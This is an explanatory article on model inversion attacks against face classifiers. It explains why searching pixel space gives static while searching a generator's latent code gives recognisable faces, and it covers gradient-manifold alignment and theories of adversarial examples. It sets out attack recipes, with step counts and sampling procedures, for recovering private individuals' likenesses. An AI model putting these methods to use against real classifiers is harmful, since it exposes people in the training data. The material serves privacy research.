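# Why inverting an image classifier in pixel space gives meaningless images, and what searching a generator's latent code changes

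## Two ways to search for an image that a classifier recognises

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Model inversion is the search for an input that a trained classifier scores highly for a chosen class. In a face recognition system the classes are people, so inverting it means searching for a picture that it scores highly as a particular person. Most of the research comes from the study of privacy. If the resulting picture resembles the real person, somebody with a copy of the network (called the target model) can learn what that person looks like without seeing the training photographs.

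The result depends heavily on what the searcher adjusts, even when the classifier, the chosen class and the measure of success are the same. Adjusting the pixels directly usually produces something close to static, which the classifier still assigns to the chosen class with high confidence. If the searcher instead adjusts the input of a trained image generator, the result is usually a recognisable picture.

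### The loss and the input gradient

A digital image is a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Each possible image is a point in a d-dimensional space called pixel space. Almost all of these points look like static, so an image whose pixels are set at random has a negligible chance of resembling a photograph.

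The target model f turns x into C numbers, the logits f_1(x) to f_C(x), one per class. Only the differences between logits affect the classifier's answer. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, giving C positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A loss on the chosen class y reduces these outputs to one number, which falls as the classifier's output shifts towards y. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of y. For these logits, it is about 0.41 if y is the first class and 2.41 if y is the third.

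Training also uses this loss, but it adjusts the network's weights, while inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The input gradient, ∇_x L, contains d derivatives, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network. For a small change of a given overall size, the loss falls most when the image moves in the direction opposite to the gradient. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats.

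The loss reaches the pixels only through the logits. Its gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the logits' own gradients, as Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, write out:

∇_x L = Σ_i (∂L/∂f_i) ∇_x f_i

With cross-entropy, the weight on the chosen class is p_y − 1, where p_y is its probability, and the weight on each other class i is p_i. These weights all shrink towards zero as p_y approaches one, so the search can stall while the picture is still poor. Several later methods change the loss for this reason. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to April 2026, describes two simple replacements. One subtracts the chosen class's logit from the largest logit among the other classes. The other is minus the chosen logit, so the input gradient is −∇_x f_y, which doesn't shrink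 merely because the classifier is confident.

Each of these losses depends only on the logits, so images with the same logits get the same loss, whether or not they look like photographs.

### From pixels to latent codes

Pixel search is the older method. In a talk, Ristenpart (2015) explained "inverting" with a medical example, in which an attacker uses a model, a value related to its output and some of a patient's details to infer the patient's genetic markers. That year, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, running gradient descent on the pixels of grey images. Against shallow networks, they recovered low-resolution faces from which people could be identified far more often than by guessing, though Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, called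 the faces blurry and hardly recognisable. On deep networks trained on colour photographs, the method failed, producing images that had little to do with the person. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by searching a generator's latent space instead, and most later work on deep classifiers has followed them.

A generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The code's length, k, is far smaller than d. For BigGAN, a widely used generator, k is 256 (Wang and Ponce, 2021, *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*). Zhang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other on a collection of images. The generator makes images from random codes, and the discriminator D scores images for how closely they resemble the collection. Training adjusts D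 to tell real images from generated ones and adjusts G to raise the scores of its images. After training, G can turn a new random code into an image of the same general kind as the collection, such as a face if it was trained on faces.

Latent search feeds this generator's output to the classifier and adjusts the code. In the two update rules below, η is the step size, R(z) is a penalty on implausible codes, and λ is the penalty's weight.

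| | Pixel search | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | the image x (d numbers) | the code z (k numbers) |
| What it minimises | L(f(x), y) | L(f(G(z)), y) + λR(z) |
| One step | x ← x − η ∇_x L(f(x), y) | z ← z − η ∇_z [L(f(G(z)), y) + λR(z)] |
| Final picture | x | G(z) |

Latent search computes the input gradient ∇_x L at the image G(z), as pixel search does, and then backpropagates it through the generator to get the latent gradient with respect to the code z.

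The penalty is needed because a generator produces images even for codes very different from the random ones used in its training, and those images can be malformed. Zhang and colleagues set R(z) = −D(G(z)), so the penalty is larger for images with a low realism score. They weighted the classification loss 100 times as heavily as this penalty, took 1,500 steps from each of five random starting codes, and kept the code with the lowest classification loss. They also changed how the generator was trained, adding a term that rewards different codes for producing images that differ in the target model's internal features. Without such differences, the classifier's output could not be used to choose between codes.

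Fang and colleagues report that later methods have mostly dropped the discriminator penalty. A discriminator measures how closely an image resembles the public images it was trained on, so the penalty can move the search away from the private person. Some methods instead clip an intermediate version of the code to a range around its average over many random samples.

### Faces as a surface in pixel space

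A toy generator might have two dials, so that k = 2. One turns a head from left to right, and the other moves a lamp around it. Each setting of the dials gives one image, which is a point in pixel space. Turning the first dial slowly moves the point along a curve, and turning both dials traces out a curved sheet. This sheet is the generator manifold, and it has two dimensions however many pixels the image has. It is curved because rotating a head is not the same as blending pixels. The face looking straight ahead lies on the sheet, but averaging a left-facing and a right-facing image gives a double exposure that lies off it.

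If we turn the pose dial slightly at one image, we can record how much each pixel value changes per unit of turn. The record has one entry per pixel value, so we can view it as a picture, with most of the change along the edges of the nose, eyes and jaw. The lamp dial gives a broad, smooth record in which one cheek brightens as the other darkens. All the weighted sums of these two records make up the tangent space at that image, which is the set of directions in which the image can change slightly while staying on the sheet. The Jacobian J is the matrix with these records as its columns, and it has d rows and k columns.

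The same construction works for real generators. *Global versus Localized Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes it one coordinate at a time. Varying one entry of the code while holding the others fixed traces a curve, and the tangents to these curves form the columns of a matrix. The surface has the full k dimensions only if no column is a weighted sum of the others, a condition that Peng and colleagues state as full column rank.

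Pose and lighting also describe real photographs fairly well. *Automatic Face Recognition from Video* (2015) argues that a small head rotation changes the image in nearly the same directions whatever the lighting, as long as lighting effects vary slowly across the face. *Representation Learning* (2012) reports that, for handwritten digits, tangent directions extracted from a trained network looked like small shifts and rotations.

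The directions in a real generator's latent space are not labelled, but it is possible to find some that change the image in recognisable ways. Wang and Ponce took several trained GANs and calculated which latent directions change the image fastest, using a matrix built from the Jacobian and a measure of perceptual difference between images. In the generators trained on faces, the strongest directions corresponded to changes such as head direction, sex or age. In BigGAN, weaker directions altered the background or the shading. The matrix's eigenvalues covered five to ten orders of magnitude, and more than half of the people in a perceptual test saw no change when the code moved along the weakest directions. So the image can vary in at most k ways, and considerably fewer of those are visible.

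The generator manifold also only approximates the set of real photographs. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. *Action Jets* (2026) cites statistical tests of the hypothesis and several attempts to estimate the surface's dimension, some using pretrained image generators. A generator approximates this surface from one collection of images. Peng and colleagues assume that the surface for public images lies close to the one for private images, which is reasonable for two sets of face photographs. Even so, the generator may not be able to reproduce the target person's face exactly.

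### What the searcher has to begin with

In the standard setting, called white-box, the searcher has the target model's weights and can therefore compute input gradients. The searcher also knows what general kind of image the model classifies and has public images of that kind, or a generator that someone else trained on them, but does not have the private training images. Zhang and colleagues split each dataset by class so that no person appeared in both the public and private parts. The generator could then supply general knowledge of faces, but anything particular to one person in the private part had to come from the target model.

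Researchers now more often use a generator that has already been trained. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) both use StyleGAN-2, trained on the public face collection FFHQ, against classifiers trained on FaceScrub and CelebA. FFHQ shares no identities with either collection. Both papers follow the recipe from Plug & Play Attacks (Struppek and colleagues, 2022), which draws many random codes, keeps those whose images the target model scores highest for the chosen class, runs gradient descent on them, and then selects among the results. When Peng and colleagues ran this recipe, they drew 2,000 codes per class and kept 100. The descent can be short, and the two 2026 papers take only 50 steps on face classifiers. Sampling therefore does part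 of the search for the right face before gradient descent begins, which matters when judging how much gradient descent contributes.

A searcher who has the classifier's weights may still lack a usable gradient. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) tried a published attack on palm-image classifiers compressed to compute with 8-bit integers. The gradient at the generated image was zero for one architecture and unavailable for another. Other searchers have no weights and can only submit images and see the model's outputs. They also tend to search a generator's latent space, using genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning when the model returns confidences, or moving away from the class boundary when it returns only a label. These black-box methods never compute an input gradient, so an explanation based on gradients does not directly apply to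 them.

Two related tasks have names that are easily confused with model inversion. Gradient inversion, which Torp and colleagues distinguish from model inversion, recovers particular training images from the weight updates that participants share while training a network together. GAN inversion searches for the latent code that reproduces a given photograph.

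## What pixel gradients look like and how far they point off the image manifold

### High confidence in unrecognisable images

An early example of pixel search is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which tested AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Each search started from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise, followed the gradient that raises one class's probability, and stopped when that probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Adding a penalty on the pixel values made them somewhat clearer but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

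The chosen class can have a high probability without a high logit if the logits for all the other classes are low enough, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*.

Nguyen and colleagues also found such images without using gradients, by changing pixel values at random and keeping the changes that raised the classifier's confidence. For a classifier of handwritten digits, this took fewer than 50 rounds. On ImageNet, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, mostly because the search was too short rather than because networks trained on large collections resist static. Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiment on AlexNet in *SPOOF* (2025) and got 25.89% with the original number of tries, about 8,000 per class, but 99.91% with 50,000. With 50,000 tries, the same search reached 79.51% and 99.49%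 on two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 respectively.

A simpler search started from a black image, changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and kept each change that raised the confidence. After 50,000 tries, the median confidence was between 96.85% and 99.61% on the three networks, with fewer than 4% of the pixels altered. Retraining the networks with unrecognisable images as an extra class didn't stop this search, although it cut the older search's result to 2.60% on ResNet-50.

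Even a search that doesn't use gradients finds these images, so they must be common in pixel space. The gradient therefore isn't the only cause of the static, but it does determine which direction pixel search moves from a given image.

### Drawing the gradient

We can draw an input gradient as a picture, with grey for zero, lighter shades for positive values and darker shades for negative ones. Peng and colleagues drew the gradients that arise during latent search and found them very noisy, whereas one might hope a face classifier's gradient would show a brighter cheek or a shifted eyebrow. They were noisy at 224 by 224 pixels with two losses, and at 64 by 64 pixels with three attack methods. Peng and colleagues computed these gradients at generated faces, so the noise appears even when the image looks realistic.

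Zhu and Cangelosi describe the noise in terms of spatial frequency. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, meaning that brightness and colour change gradually from pixel to pixel. Input gradients often have large high-frequency components, which push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Pixel search adds up many such steps, producing a fine-grained pattern that photographs don't contain.

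But looking at a gradient can mislead us about how much of it points along the image manifold, so we have to measure that. If a gradient were the sum of a faint, face-like pattern and static with three times the norm, we would see only the static.

### The alignment score

At an image on the generator manifold, any gradient g splits uniquely into a part t in the tangent space and a part n perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖g‖² = ‖t‖² + ‖n‖². The alignment score is ‖t‖/‖g‖, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. The score is 1 if the gradient lies in the tangent space and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to it.

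To compute t, Peng and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to the Jacobian J. This gives k perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same tangent space as J's columns. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix U,

alignment score = ‖U Uᵀ g‖ / ‖g‖

Suppose pixel space had only three dimensions and the tangent space were the plane of the first two. The gradient (3, 4, 12) has length 13 and its tangent part (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so the score is 5/13, or about 0.38. Only 25/169 of the squared length, about 15%, lies in the plane. The score is the square root of this share, so it makes the gradient look closer to the plane than the share does.

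The score is also a ratio of two rates of descent. For small steps of equal length, the loss falls at a rate of ‖g‖ when the image moves against the full gradient, and at a rate of at most ‖t‖ when it stays on the manifold. With a score of 0.09, a step against the full gradient lowers the loss about 11 times as fast as the best step along the manifold. The signal along the manifold can still be strong when the score is low, if the full gradient is very long.

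Even a vector unrelated to images has some part in the tangent space. Suppose we rotate the coordinates so that the tangent space is spanned by the first k of the d axes. A random vector of length one has no preferred direction, so the squares of its d coordinates all have the same average. They add up to one, so that average is 1/d, and the first k add up to k/d on average. The score is the square root of this sum, or about √(k/d). Its standard deviation across random vectors is about 1/√(2d), which is 0.006 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, so a measured score can be clearly above chance and still be very small.

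A perfect score, with the whole gradient in the manifold's tangent space, is possible in principle, though real classifiers are far from it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) describes an idealised classifier whose logit for each class is log p(x|y)/p(x), the logarithm of how much more probable the image is within that class than overall. If moving off the manifold makes an image less probable by the same factor in every class, that factor cancels in the ratio. The logits then don't change, so the gradient has no component pointing off the manifold.

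### Face classifiers score close to chance

Peng and colleagues measured the score throughout latent search on ordinary face classifiers. In one experiment they generated 1,000 images for each of 25 people at 64 by 64 pixels, using a generator with k = 100, and computed the score every ten steps for 1,200 steps. The scores were only slightly above the chance value of √(100/12,288), or about 0.090. They were also only slightly above chance, about 0.058, at 224 by 224 pixels with a generator with k = 512. The paper plots the distributions of these scores but doesn't give averages.

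A score of 0.09 means that 0.09², or about 0.8%, of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space, and more than 99% is off the manifold. The angle between the gradient and the tangent space is about 85 degrees.

The average alignment score also stayed roughly flat during the search while the classifier's confidence rose steadily, so a gradual turn of the gradient towards the manifold doesn't explain why the search succeeds. When Peng and colleagues compared versions of one classifier saved at different points in its training, the score hardly changed with test accuracy.

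Changing the generator had more effect. A generator with k = 128, for which chance is about 0.102, gave higher scores than two with k = 100 on the same type of classifier. It receives the class label as an extra input, which Peng and colleagues credit for the improvement. Because the score depends on the generator as well as the classifier, a low score could partly reflect a generator that lacks the relevant directions.

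Those measurements used generated faces. For real training photographs, Peng and colleagues used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generation system. Its encoder compresses an image into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code, so the decoder can serve as the generator. The decoder turns 256 numbers into a 64 by 64 image with 12,288 pixel values, so chance is √(256/12,288), or about 0.144. The two ordinary classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18. Most of the increase from 0.09 comes from having 256 tangent directions instead of 100. The lower score exceeds chance by about as much as a single random vector might.

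Measurements like this require a lot of storage. The tangent directions for about 2,700 photographs took up roughly 30 gigabytes, and at 224 by 224 pixels each Jacobian would be about 150 times as large.

### Digit classifiers score well above chance

Bordt and colleagues had earlier found much higher scores for handwritten digits. Nobody knows the exact manifold of real images, so they built a dataset with a known one. They trained an autoencoder with a 10-number code on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used its decoder to generate new digits of 32 by 32 pixels. These all lie on a 10-dimensional surface, and the decoder's derivatives give the exact tangent space at each one. A small classifier they trained on the new digits reached a test accuracy above 99%.

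Here the part of the ordinary classifier's gradient in the tangent space averaged 0.31 of the gradient's length, where chance would give √(10/1,024), or about 0.1. That is about 9.6% of the squared length, ten times as much as chance would give. For a robust classifier, trained so that small deliberate changes to the pixels don't change its answer, the average was 0.68, or 46% of the squared length. Both groups found that most of an ordinary gradient points off the manifold, but their results differ considerably on how far the part along the manifold exceeds chance.

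During training, the score started at chance, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. With robust training, it did not fall.

Bordt and colleagues also proved that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradients align with the data manifold. In their example, the data lie on a curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The sign of the first coordinate determines the class. The classifier with the widest margin classifies every test point correctly, and its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. The gradient therefore lies in the curve's tangent space for almost half of the data and is exactly perpendicular to it for almost half.

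### Why the two sets of measurements differ

The table lists each score next to its chance level. The last column is the share of the squared length that lies in the tangent space, divided by the share expected by chance.

| Images and source of the tangent space | k | d | Chance | Ordinary classifiers | Times chance (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces, GAN (Peng and colleagues) | 100 | 12,288 | 0.090 | slightly above chance | not stated |
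| Generated faces, larger GAN (Peng and colleagues) | 512 | 150,528 | 0.058 | slightly above chance | not stated |
| Training faces, autoencoder (Peng and colleagues) | 256 | 12,288 | 0.144 | 0.15 and 0.18 | about 1.1 and 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, autoencoder (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.27 | about 1.6 |
| Generated digits, known manifold (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.31 | about 10 |

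The CIFAR-10 row is the most helpful for comparing the two groups. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and the 0.27 is an average over the images in a user study. On these photographs, Bordt and colleagues got a result close to the higher of the two results for training faces. The digits are the exception, so the disagreement seems to depend more on the images and the method of finding the manifold than on which group did the measuring.

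The digits have only ten classes and vary in fewer ways than the faces. The digit classifier was also trained on images that lie exactly on the manifold used for the measurement. For the faces, the tangent space came from a generator or autoencoder trained on other images, so the score may count some real facial variation as off-manifold.

When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, k stayed at 10, but the score expected by chance fell to 0.012, and the measured scores fell too. They suspect that alignment gets harder as k/d shrinks. They also switched to a different network for the larger images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of k/d.

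At the other extreme, the score becomes uninformative as k approaches d, because the tangent space then contains nearly every direction and any vector scores close to 1. Bordt and colleagues cite this as one reason they did not use the most powerful generators of the time, whose latent codes were nearly as large as the images.

The choice of k is partly arbitrary. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* uses 144 dimensions for CIFAR-10, while *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses 128, which lowers the chance level from about 0.22 to 0.20. *Persistent Classification* (2024) projects gradients without a decoder, using component vectors extracted from the dataset. It also divides the gradient's full length by its projected length, so larger numbers mean worse alignment. Scores from different papers are hard to compare unless each paper reports its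 chance level.

### Whether the tangent part carries class information

A low score doesn't show whether the small tangent part helps find the right face. That part might contain most of what the classifier has learned about the person, or it might be mostly a chance result of the projection.

Bordt and colleagues drew the two parts separately for the digit classifier. The tangent part had visible strokes, and the perpendicular part was a scatter of unrelated spots. They showed such pairs to 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning, and asked which picture was more structured or whether the two were similar. In 600 showings, the students chose the tangent part 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. The remaining 20 answers fit the third option, that the two were similar.

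That result is overwhelming, but it is about structure, which the decoder can supply by itself. Bordt and colleagues note that a vector drawn at random from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier. Some of their pictures do suggest class information. For an image of a 3, the tangent part of the gradient for that class was negative where extra strokes would turn it into an 8. But these are selected examples, and the students weren't asked about them.

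In a second task, the students compared two pictures derived from the gradient for the same digit. They chose the higher-scoring picture as more structured by 315 to 143, although the average scores were close, at 0.38 and 0.32. In a third, they judged which of two pictures better highlighted the object in a CIFAR-10 photograph. They preferred the gradient multiplied by the image, which scored 0.43 on average, to the plain gradient by 217 to 36. This task comes closer to testing relevance, but multiplying by the image adds some of the object's outline to the picture, whatever the gradient contains.

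Scoring above chance isn't evidence of class information either. Bordt and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random labels, and it still learned some properties of the manifold even though the labels were unrelated to the images. A blurred random pattern would probably score above √(k/d) too, because many of a generator's tangent directions are smooth.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested more directly whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. A classifier passed if the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. Robust classifiers passed consistently, but some ordinary ones failed badly.

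Shah and colleagues also built images from two blocks placed in random order. One contained a digit that determined the class, and the other contained a pattern that was the same for every class. The gradients of ordinary classifiers highlighted both blocks, while those of robust classifiers highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting of the fixed pattern to leakage between images, since the pattern in one image occupies the position of the digit in another. So a gradient can have a clear shape and still highlight a part of the image that doesn't affect its class. Bordt and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the tangent space stops being a good guide to importance when an image contains objects irrelevant to its class.

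The scores also don't cover the static that pixel search ends with, because a tangent space exists only at points on the manifold. Every measurement here was made at a generated image, a photograph or an autoencoder's reconstruction of one. The scores therefore describe the direction in which pixel search leaves the manifold, and the gradient could behave differently once the search has left.

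## Why training leaves a classifier with such gradients

Training adjusts a classifier's weights only to improve its answers on the training images. Those images vary in far fewer ways than pixel space allows, so training does little or nothing to constrain how the classifier responds to other kinds of change. Researchers disagree about whether the off-manifold part of the gradient is random noise left over from the network's initial weights or real information about the class, in patterns that people can't see.

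### A linear classifier that keeps its random start

The noise explanation is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single logit, f(x) = w · x, whose input gradient is w at every image. Suppose all the training images lie in a flat subspace P of pixel space. The derivative of w · x with respect to w is x, so each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training images to w, and that sum lies in P. The part of w perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the logit of any image in P, so test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

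Suppose the learned part of w has length 0.1 and the leftover part has length 1. The whole gradient then has length √(0.01 + 1), or about 1.005, so the alignment score is 0.1/1.005, or just under 0.1. When pixel search takes a step along w, the leftover part produces about 99% (1/1.01) of the rise in the logit. The image gains a pattern that looks like static because it is a copy of the random starting weights.

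### The theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σ_i u_i max(0, w_i · x)

Neuron i is active when w_i · x is positive and outputs zero otherwise (the ReLU rule). Each output weight u_i is set randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, so training changes only the vectors w_i. Their entries start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, as is standard. The training set can have any size and any labels, as long as its inputs lie in a subspace P of dimension k.

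Each update to w_i is again a weighted sum of training images, so the part of w_i perpendicular to P never moves. At an image in P, the input gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the active neurons. Its perpendicular part n is therefore a sum of random vectors that training has not changed. Which neurons are active depends only on the parts of the weights inside P, so the selection doesn't favour perpendicular parts that cancel. If a of the m neurons are active, each of the d − k perpendicular coordinates of the sum has variance a/(md), and the expected squared length is a(d − k)/(md). Random sums this long rarely stray far from their expected length, which gives the bound

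‖n‖ ≥ √(a(d − k) / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16). For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with k = 100 and half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.50 and the typical length about 0.70. The chance of falling below the bound is negligible.

The gradient along the data can be much smaller. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) points out that inputs are usually about √d apart. The output therefore needs to change at an average rate of only about 1/√d along the line between two inputs, or 0.009 for these images. This estimate ignores logarithmic factors, which can be substantial at this size. The theorem also bounds only the perpendicular part of the gradient, so it doesn't predict a particular alignment score.

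Melamed and colleagues proved separately that a small perpendicular change flips the classifier's answer. A long gradient doesn't guarantee this, because neurons switch on and off along the way. The same direction works for every image in P, though the distance varies. The proof requires the number of perpendicular dimensions to exceed the number of neurons by a logarithmic factor.

The theory also suggests two ways to shrink the leftover. One is to start with smaller weights. The perpendicular gradient is proportional to their size, so reducing their variance from 1/d to about 1/d² cuts the gradient's length to at most 1/√d. The other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This multiplies the leftover by (1 − ηλ) each time, where η is the step size and λ is now the strength of the decay, and nothing in the training data increases the leftover again.

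Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks. Their data were random points from a 28-dimensional sphere and handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, both in a 784-dimensional space. As they shrank the first layer's starting weights, the decision boundary moved further away in directions perpendicular to the data subspace, while its distance within the subspace hardly changed.

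The theory also fits the start of training on digits, where Bordt and colleagues found that the alignment score started at chance and rose. It doesn't explain why the score later fell, because the leftover weights can't grow.

### Signal that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers respond to invisible patterns because those patterns predict the class. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function φ(x) of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of yφ(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can make that average negative by changing each image slightly. Ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust.

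Their mathematical model shows how such features can dominate a gradient. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier uses the sign of x · Σ⁻¹μ, and the gradient of that product with respect to x is Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, each entry of the gradient is the corresponding entry of μ divided by the variance in that direction.

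Suppose a visible pattern has class averages of ±1 and variance 1, while a faint one has averages of ±0.1 and variance 0.001. Used alone, the visible pattern classifies 84% of images correctly and the faint one 99.9%. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and 100, so its gradient points almost entirely along the faint pattern. A shift of 0.2 in that direction moves the faint pattern's average for one class to its average for the other. A classifier can therefore have a large gradient along a pattern too faint to see, even if its random initial weights have left no trace. In this model, robust training acts as though the variances were larger. This reduces the faint pattern's weight most, because its variance is small, and the gradient turns towards the visible difference between the classes.

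To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues picked a class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that class, and relabelled the image to match, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels. When they had picked the classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, they relabelled every image of one class as the same other class, so the visible object always suggested the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

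Some of this accuracy may come from visible patterns. For the version with random classes, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to faint robust features that the pixel changes introduced. This objection is weaker for the second version, because the original object's much stronger features all point to the wrong class.

The invisible patterns may also be related to visible ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well but are easy to alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations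 from them alone.

### Telling noise from signal

The two explanations make different predictions about networks trained on the same data from different random starts. If the off-manifold gradient is leftover noise, it should differ from one network to the next. Melamed and Caruana proved this for two-layer networks, where the cosine between the two networks' off-manifold gradients is typically around 1/√(d − k), or 0.009 for the face images above. If the gradient is a signal in the data, both networks should learn it, and pixel changes that fool one should often fool the other.

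Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found evidence for both. Ordinary gradient steps on one CIFAR-10 network often produced changes that also fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then searched for changes that fooled the first network but not a group of ten others. These were just as easy to find and rarely fooled new networks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes. Crawford and colleagues used the same method, then applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to the altered images.

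| Result | Ordinary gradient steps | Changes chosen not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Also fool a newly trained network (Nakkiran) | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the relabelled images (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Keep the intended wrong class after random flips, crops and so on (Crawford and colleagues) | 95.1% | 3.9% |

The 2.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing because the new network had learned to link the visible objects with the wrong labels.

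The size of the change also affects how much other networks respond to it. Crawford and colleagues measured how much successful attacks on one network altered the combined output of four others, relative to the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the successful attacks altered the output by less than a tenth of that difference. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Pixel search usually changes the image much more than that, which suggests that separately trained networks share most of the patterns it builds up. But this is extrapolated from small changes made to photographs, and the five networks had the same architecture, which could account for some of the agreement.

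Architecture can't fully explain these gradients. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also more easily fooled by image changes designed to fool the ResNet-50, as we would expect if they were learning the same features as the ResNet-50.

Noise can also enter during training. Nakkiran built a dataset of nearly black and nearly white images, gave 10% of them the wrong label, and trained a ResNet-18 on it. The network was robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had memorised almost every label, however, changes of 0.01 per pixel value changed its prediction on almost all test images, although a simple linear classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9. A similar effect might explain why the alignment score fell late in the training on digits.

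### When a gradient lies on the manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* approaches the problem from the other side, asking what kind of classifier would have a gradient in the tangent space. It compares how much a model's output f changes when we add random noise u to an image with how much it changes when we add only the off-manifold part of that noise, u_off:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

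The paper's first theorem shows that this ratio approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold as the noise shrinks to zero. For small noise u, the output changes by about g · u, where g is the gradient. The average square of that change is proportional to ‖g‖² for the full noise and to ‖n‖² for the off-manifold part of the noise, where n is the off-manifold part of g. The ratio is therefore ‖n‖²/‖g‖², or one minus the square of the alignment score, and a gradient lies exactly on the manifold when the model is insensitive to small changes off it. This nearly restates what alignment means and doesn't explain why a trained network lacks it, but it does suggest what to change in training.

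The second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of each class for every image. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class densities, which the proof assumes lie in the tangent space of the data manifold. Parts of the image that are independent of the class cancel out, and the rest of the gradient lies on what the paper calls the signal manifold.

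If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the background is unrelated to the animal, changing the background moves the image along the data manifold but not along the signal manifold. The paper defines the signal as the smallest set of pixels that leaves the rest of the image independent of the class. This definition has limits, which the paper acknowledges. With many varied classes, for example, the background may carry information about the class. A set of pixels also can't separate a person's identity from the lighting on their face, since both affect the same pixels. An alignment score based on a generator's tangent space counts changes in either as on-manifold, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean the gradient reflects the person's identity.

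The theorem is compatible with the proof by Bordt and colleagues that a perfectly accurate classifier can have a badly aligned gradient, because accuracy depends only on the classifier's answers at real images, while a gradient also depends on its outputs around them. If the data lie exactly on a surface, class probabilities are undefined everywhere else. The theorem therefore assumes a slightly noisy version of the data distribution that covers the surrounding space, so the result depends partly on that choice.

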